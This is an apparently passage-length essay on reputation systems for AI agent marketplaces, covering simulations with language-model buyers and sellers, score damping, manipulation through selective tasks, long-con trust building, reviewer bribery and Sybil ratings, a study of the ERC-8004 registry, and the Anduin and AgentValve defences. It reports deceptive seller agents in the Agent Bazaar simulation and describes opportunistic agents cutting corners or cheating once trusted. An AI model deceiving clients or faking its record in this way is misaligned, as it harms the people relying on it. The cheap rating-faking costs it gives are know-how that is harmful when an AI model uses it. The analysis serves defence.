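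Bad ratings also have little effect if buyers don't use them. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while deceptive sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers, which ran on three frontier models, did not use this difference systematically. Still, when 9 of the 12 sellers were deceptive, those nine took only 10 to 17% of the revenue, partly because buyers turned down more of the suspicious listings. Buyers did better with software that made them more sceptical.

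*CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that reputation worked significantly less well than having the same models meet repeatedly. The models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. Giving them more information about an agent's past slightly reduced cooperation. The models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations, which suggests that they had trouble interpreting an agent's record.

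*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) isolates the incentive with a donation game. A donor can give up an amount, c, to give another agent a larger benefit, b, but the recipient can never repay that donor. A self-interested agent should therefore help only if public gossip about it makes others more likely to help it later, and if the future help it would lose by refusing is worth more than c.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which a reputation system prevented cooperation from collapsing among language-model agents. The agents learned about one another from direct encounters and gossip, strengthened ties with reputable partners and cut ties with disreputable ones. Losing partners is a clear consequence of bad behaviour, which may have strengthened the incentive to cooperate. But it also leaves an agent with an undeservedly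 bad reputation fewer chances to correct it.

### Why reputations fade

Even an agent that understands the value of a good reputation may not protect it forever. The economics paper *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models clients who see only imperfect signals of what a seller does and are unsure whether it is committed to good work or would cut corners whenever that paid. It proves that an opportunistic seller can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be in its interest if clients knew it was opportunistic.

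Clients who are almost sure that a seller is reliable will blame a single failure on bad luck, so the seller can cut corners now and then with little harm to its reputation. But over a long enough period, the extra failures add up, and clients can tell what it is doing.

Clients can take a very long time to detect a careless agent from its failures. Suppose a careful translator fails on 5% of tasks, while one that occasionally skips its final revision fails on 7%. A single failure is only 1.4 times as likely to come from the careless translator. If the translator is careless, clients need to check about 1,200 tasks, on average, before the evidence favours carelessness by 100 to 1. If they check only one task in ten, the translator will have completed about 12,000 tasks by then. An opportunistic agent could therefore profit from its reputation for years before clients found out.

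The theorem also assumes that the seller's type never changes. If it might change, clients always have a reason to keep watching, and the seller has a reason to keep proving itself. AI agents are more like sellers whose type might change, because their operators can change the underlying model. This is another reason to give old results less weight.

### When scores react too fast

Giving new results too much weight causes the opposite problem. Suppose 100 clients use A and B, each of which can finish 60 jobs a day on time. A starts with 70 clients and B with 30, so 10 of A's jobs are late. The table compares what happens if all clients move to the agent with the better score that day and if only a tenth of A's clients do:

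| Day | Jobs for A and B, if everyone moves | Late jobs | Jobs for A and B, if a tenth move | Late jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 and 30 | 10 | 70 and 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 and 100 | 40 | 63 and 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 100 and 0 | 40 | 57 and 43 | 0 |

If everyone moves, 40 jobs are late every day from then on, even though the two agents have enough capacity for all 100. If a tenth move, the problem disappears by the third day.

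Faster feedback made things worse in Yu's first simulation too. When overloaded agents dropped expired requests and told the clients immediately, the cycles became shorter, and the reliable agents he tracked had an average reputation of 0.43 instead of 0.53.

The waiting periods that Tomašev and colleagues suggest before an agent can bid again would slow such swings. They would work best if they ended at different times for different agents, because otherwise many agents would return to the market together. A fee that rises with each reassignment would make a client switch only when it expected a large improvement. A damping factor slows down the score itself. Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for it, but a simple version would be:

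new score = old score + d × (result − old score)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a smaller d means more damping. Suppose the assistant always picks the agent with the higher score, starting with A at 0.864 and B at 0.800:

| d | Failures in a row before B overtakes A | Tasks until A's average score is below B's, if A's success rate drops to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
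| 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 25 |

With d at 0.1, the assistant would leave A after one unlucky job. With d at 0.02, it would stay through three failures in a row, but it would need about 25 tasks to notice a real decline. The right value depends on how hard it is to switch translators. For brochures, the assistant can easily switch between jobs, so a score that responds fairly quickly makes sense. For a long contract, a new translator would have to learn the terminology, which justifies more damping.

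Damping also conflicts with the circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for cutting off an agent whose score drops suddenly. With d at 0.02, five failures in a row would lower A's score only from 0.864 to 0.781, which would not trip a circuit breaker set to react to a fall of more than 0.1. The assistant should therefore base its alarms on the latest results and use the damped score only to decide which agent gets the next job.

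## How can reputation be manipulated, and what does it cost?

An agent's record can mislead delegators even when everyone involved is honest. An operator can also distort it on purpose, and each of the four stages offers a different way to do so:

| Stage | Manipulation | Cost to the manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Taking only easy tasks | Fees from the harder tasks |
| Scoping | Behaving well until a large task arrives | Time, and the business lost afterwards |
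| Monitoring | Colluding with whoever checks the work | A bribe, or the cost of running the checker |
| Updating | Buying or inventing praise, or making false complaints about rivals | Less than a cent per entry in some markets |

### True records that mislead

Suppose a translation agent succeeds on 95% of product descriptions and 75% of contracts. If it does equal numbers of both, its success rate is 85%. It can raise that to 95% by declining contracts, without translating any better. Every entry in its record is true, so checking the entries wouldn't reveal the selection. Scoring each kind of work separately helps, as long as delegators don't use the score for one kind to judge another, but the agent can still pick the shortest contracts. A market that logged declined offers would at least make the selection visible.

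An agent can also earn a good record honestly and then exploit it on one large task. The best-known example involves people. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Other accounts pressed the project's maintainer to share control, and over about two years Jia Tan gained enough trust to publish releases. The February 2024 release contained a hidden back door that would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March because remote logins on his test system were taking about half a second too long. Few stable systems had installed the release by then.

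Any score based on Jia Tan's accepted contributions would have been excellent in January 2024. Reading the public source code would also have missed part of the malicious code, which was only in the packaged release. A delegator should therefore inspect what the agent delivers.

An AI agent could build up such a record much faster. Under the purchasing assistant's €50 limit on expected loss, an agent needs 38 flawless tasks to qualify for a contract that puts €2,000 at risk. At €40 a task, it would earn €1,520 in fees while qualifying. Penalties that grow with reputation deter the agent from cheating on that contract only if its operator wants to keep trading under the same name, and whitewashing lets the operator start again under a new name.

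### When the checker is dishonest

Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will approve an AI agent's bad translation by majority vote about 10% of the time. If one of them always approves the agent's work, that rises to 36%, because only one of the other two has to make a mistake. If two collude to approve the agent's work, every bad translation passes. In a market where anyone can register as a reviewer, the agent's operator could run two of the three itself.

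A reviewer profits from a bribe if it is worth more than the future work they can expect to lose by taking it. Suppose a translator can save €40 by doing careless work and offers all of it to the reviewer. The assistant has a second, honest reviewer recheck some of the approved translations, and this reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones they recheck. If the first reviewer would lose €600 of future work when caught, the assistant must recheck more than 7% of approvals to make the bribe unprofitable. If they would lose only €100, the share rises to 44%. A new reviewer with little future work to lose therefore needs closer supervision than an established one, even if both are equally skilled.

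### Praise, complaints and the price of each

An operator can also write its own reviews, which requires neither bribes nor patience. It does this through Sybil identities, which are many identities that one party runs and passes off as independent.

A few false entries can change which agent gets the task. Three invented successes would raise agent B's Beta score from 0.80 to 0.875, above agent A's 0.864. Two invented failures would lower A's score from 0.864 to 0.79, below B's 0.80. A failure changes a good agent's score more than a success does. Starting from 0.864, one more success would raise A's score by 0.006, while one more failure would lower it by 0.038.

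If a market accepts ratings only from paying clients, false complaints become much more expensive than false praise. To complain about A twice, B's operator would have to buy two translations from A for €120. To praise B, the operator can pay B's fee through a fake client and get the money back, minus transaction costs. Requiring proof of payment therefore protects agents from their rivals better than it protects delegators from inflated scores.

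### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004, the standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, provides evidence from a system that is already in use. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a token that can point to a registration file describing the agent.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can submit a number with optional tags, without showing that they have used the agent.
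- The validation registry lets agents request independent checks of their work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on the main networks, so the study has no data on collusion with verifiers.

The three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Reviewers had still submitted 155,300 pieces of feedback about 34,461 agents. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents gave no address for a registration file, so clients could not have learned from the registry what those agents offered.

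At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent, such as a payment reference or a task number. Because reviewers may simply have left this out, Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer used by x402, a common payment protocol for agents. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others could have used free services or paid in another way, but the result makes it unlikely that most of the feedback came from paying customers.

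The numbers were hard to compare because reviewers used the same field for ratings, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even under the single tag "review", some appeared to rate out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent's average could therefore be meaningless even if nobody had manipulated it.

### Why moving a score costs so little

Xiong and colleagues then calculated how many perfect ratings an agent would need to raise its average above 90 out of 100, using only tags that appeared to follow a 100-point scale:

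perfect ratings needed = existing ratings × (90 − average) / (100 − 90)

An agent with 4 ratings that average 80 would need 4 more. On each blockchain, the median agent needed just one, and 68 to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Long records are harder to move, but rated agents had only about 2 to 7 pieces of feedback each on average. The reviewer pays nothing except the transaction fee:

| Blockchain | Median cost of crossing the threshold | Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | Feedback from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other feedback |
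|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

If the purchasing assistant used such ratings in its Beta rule, faking the 38 flawless tasks needed for a €2,000 contract would cost about $2, even on Ethereum.

The standard also sets no practical limit on the size of a rating, so a single extreme value can move a plain average as far as the reviewer likes. This works even against the agent with the most feedback, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Using the median would stop this attack, because a manipulator would need about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. For an agent with four honest ratings, though, that many false ratings would still cost only a few cents.

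Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base, among those whose payments they could trace, had received $0.70, or 259 times what an attacker would pay to cross the threshold. But a manipulator gains only the extra business that the higher score brings in. The study shows that manipulation is cheap and apparently common, but it did not test whether delegators act on these scores, so it does not show how much anyone lost.

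### How the study identified Sybil identities

A blockchain account needs the network's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent this currency to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source. They analyzed the three blockchains together, so they linked a reviewer on Ethereum to one on Base if the same source had funded both.

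Shared funding does not prove shared control, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can have the same first funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funding sources, but this would not remove exchanges that pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. Users of a platform that covers their first fees would also share a first funder. The study doesn't discuss exchange wallets and gives no false-positive rate. The method can also miss Sybil identities if their operator funds each one from a separate source.

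Some large groups of reviewers behaved in ways that make coordination much more likely. On BSC, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions after that.

The evidence is less clear for smaller groups. On Base, the study flagged 92.6% of the feedback that came with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for feedback without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claimed proofs are worthless because the standard doesn't verify them. However, the researchers could trace payment codes in 669 of these records, and all but one led to a real payment into the same escrow service. Sybil identities may have been paying one another, or the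 method may have flagged real customers. The general finding of widespread coordination seems sound, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The decreases aren't necessarily sabotage, because a script that gives every agent 70 would lower the average of an agent whose other clients gave it 85.

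### Is scoring someone else's job?

Defenders of the standard can reply that it doesn't claim to provide a trustworthy score. The reputation registry stores feedback and leaves scoring to others. Its specification warns that averages over all reviewers are vulnerable to Sybil identities, and callers of its summary function must choose which reviewers to include. They can also limit the summary to feedback with a single tag, or use an outside service with a more sophisticated formula.

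Xiong and colleagues accept that this is the intended design but find that it doesn't yet work. To choose reviewers, a delegator has to know which ones are reliable, and the systems meant to rate them don't exist yet. Filtering feedback by tag doesn't help when reviewers use the same tag on different scales. Outside services have to start from the same feedback, nearly all of which lacks evidence of a real task. Some projects, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores, but only their own users benefit.

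The reply is a fair defence of the standard, but it is little help to a delegator that has to choose an agent today. If the purchasing assistant counted only feedback from companies it knows, it would find none for most agents.

Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales for each tag, a limit on how much one reviewer can influence a score, and a check that a real payment or task lies behind each rating. They also want the cost of influencing a score to rise with the value at stake. They sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after the team commented. The version of 20 October 2026 still concludes that the registry cannot serve as a trust signal. The market has grown since the data ended in May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a proposal for limiting agents' losses to fraud, cites a count of more than 550,000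 registered agents by October, so the percentages describe an early stage of the market.

### Why no neutral score can keep Sybil identities out

Better formulas can make manipulation harder, but only up to a limit. *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) represents a reputation system as a network in which each link shows how one participant rates another. It calls a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and treats every participant alike. A plain average is symmetric, and so is the original form of PageRank. The paper proves that no symmetric function can resist Sybil identities unless it is trivial, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

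The proof relies on copying the network. Suppose agent A has the best score, and the operator of a bad agent creates a fake copy of every participant and every rating. One fake agent then has the same position in the copy as A has in the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. The operator now controls an agent that ties for first place, however badly it works. At the median fee on Base, copying all 122,798 pieces of feedback there would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the fake agents. In practice, a manipulator would need to fake far less.

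A designer can avoid the result in two ways. The first is to make identities or ratings harder to create, for example with the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed. The second is to give up symmetry and measure reputation from a starting point that the manipulator can't copy, such as the agents a delegator already trusts. Cheng and Friedman describe conditions under which the second approach resists Sybil identities.

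Starting reputation calculations from trusted agents doesn't prevent all manipulation, because honest participants sometimes trust dishonest ones. An operator that wins an honest participant's trust can pass that trust on to its own fake identities. The defence can only limit the total influence those identities gain, so that a thousand of them have no more than one would.

### Measuring trust as a flow

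In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to payments. They did the research at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments. Their system treats past payments as evidence of trust, so it needs no ratings.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has paid a terminology service €40. Two other companies have used both that service and agent B. The first company paid €80 to each, and the second paid €10 to each. Trust can then flow from the assistant to the terminology service, on to either company, and from there to B. Each link can carry no more trust than the amount paid.

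The maximum flow is the most that can get from one end to the other through all the pipes together. Here it is 40. The two companies could carry 90 between them, but everything has to pass through the assistant's own €40 link first. Anduin has three ways of turning this network into a score:

| Rule | How it treats the assistant's €40 link | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | Both companies share it | 40 |
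| Sum | Each company gets its own copy, so they add 40 and 10 | 50 |
| Amplified flow | The companies share two copies, worth 80 in total | 80 |

Suppose the operator of a bad translator, X, creates 1,000 fake companies that pass €1 million to X and back. X's score stays at 0 under all three rules because no path connects the assistant to the fake companies. To create a path, the fake companies have to pay the terminology service, and the operator doesn't get that money back. If they pay it €30 in total, X's score cannot exceed 30, however many fake companies there are.

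Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. They looked at 813 buyers who later paid an established provider that they had not used before. For each rule, they measured how often it had ranked that provider first, and how much a manipulator would have to spend to put its own agent first, or in the top five, for all 813 buyers:

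| Rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-five place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Count buyers who share a provider with you | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

Plain maximum flow is hard to manipulate, but it ranks providers poorly because no score can exceed the assistant's own spending, and many providers tie at that limit. Amplified flow predicts almost as well as counting buyers who share a provider, and manipulating it to reach first place costs 23 times as much.

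The $8,259 buys first place with every buyer under the most expensive of the three rules, and equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. A top-five place costs 4% of their spending, which matters if delegators choose from a shortlist. Manipulating the ranking for only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs $291. A manipulator could recover that with one overpriced job. The cost of an attack depends on past payments, not on the value of the next task, so a delegator that normally makes small purchases gets little protection when it needs a valuable contract translated.

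The net cost may also be lower, since the fake companies receive real services that they could use or resell. Ramji and colleagues assume that the manipulator has no genuine customers and owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. An operator that patiently sold good, cheap services, as Jia Tan contributed good code, would violate both assumptions.

Payments are also weak evidence of quality. In about half of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, and a payment counts the same whether or not the buyer was satisfied. The test measured whether the rules predicted buyers' choices, not their satisfaction.

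### Limiting the payment instead of the ranking

AgentValve, a prototype by Zhang, Luo and Kate, uses trust to limit how much a client may pay an agent. Each link in its network has a monetary limit. Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest operator's agents with €10. Any payment from the honest part of the network to the dishonest part has to cross one of those two links, so honest clients can never have more than €20 at risk at once, even if the operator creates thousands of identities that trust one another with €1,000 each.

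When a client makes a payment, the system reserves the same amount of capacity on every link along the route, so two payments can't rely on the same trust. The client's feedback then decides what happens to it:

- After positive feedback, the reserved capacity becomes available again, and the client's direct link to the agent grows by the amount paid.
- After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, the capacity becomes available again but nothing is added.
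- After negative feedback, the reserved capacity disappears for good.

Zhang and colleagues added as many as 10,000 Sybil identities in simulations. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two rules that only totalled positive feedback. The result follows from the design, so the simulations mainly confirm that the limit works as calculated.

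AgentValve limits the amount at risk at one time, but not total losses over the years. An operator can do honest work, earn more capacity and then cheat up to the new limit. If clients don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the system restores the capacity and the agent can cheat again. This is a serious weakness for contract translation, where mistakes may take a year to surface. The limit also applies only to the payment. If the purchasing assistant pays €60 for a translation, the limit covers the €60 but not the €2,000 of damage from a wrong liability clause.

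Negative feedback lets a malicious buyer file false complaints that destroy trust between honest agents. The buyer must first pay honest agents to obtain any capacity of its own. If a route can have up to six links, each euro the buyer pays can destroy at most €5 of capacity elsewhere. A tighter calculation in the same paper lowers that maximum to €4. A lower limit on route length would reduce the damage but block more honest payments.

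### What newcomers pay

Both designs ignore praise from strangers, so a good agent with no connections looks the same as a fake one. In Anduin, a new provider has no score until it receives a payment from a buyer who shares a provider with the delegator. New buyers have no past payments to start from, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that they begin with a curated list of providers. Most buyers in the data may have had too little history to benefit much. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 bought anything in the following 30 days.

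AgentValve lets a new provider pay for its first connection. The system starts with a set of trusted participants, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest. A newcomer pays a non-refundable fee, and one of these participants extends it the same amount of trust, if that participant's budget for newcomers allows. To accept a €60 job, agent B would have to pay a €60 fee, so it would earn nothing on the first job. If the client is satisfied, B can use the same €60 of trust for the next client. Over ten such jobs done one after another, the fee comes to 10% of B's income. To do all ten at once, B might have to pay €600 before it starts.

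The fee must be at least as much as a dishonest operator could steal once it is trusted, or the operator could profit from buying trust. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, which makes it similar to the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Established agents can also find it hard to trade while the network is sparse. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. In 44 cases, the two parties did not have enough trust between them to support the payment by any route. Limits on the number and length of routes blocked others, so only 13 payments went through under the strictest limits and 50 under the loosest. In artificial networks of up to 8,192 participants, nearly all payments succeeded under loose limits, but every participant began with six links to others, which newcomers lack.
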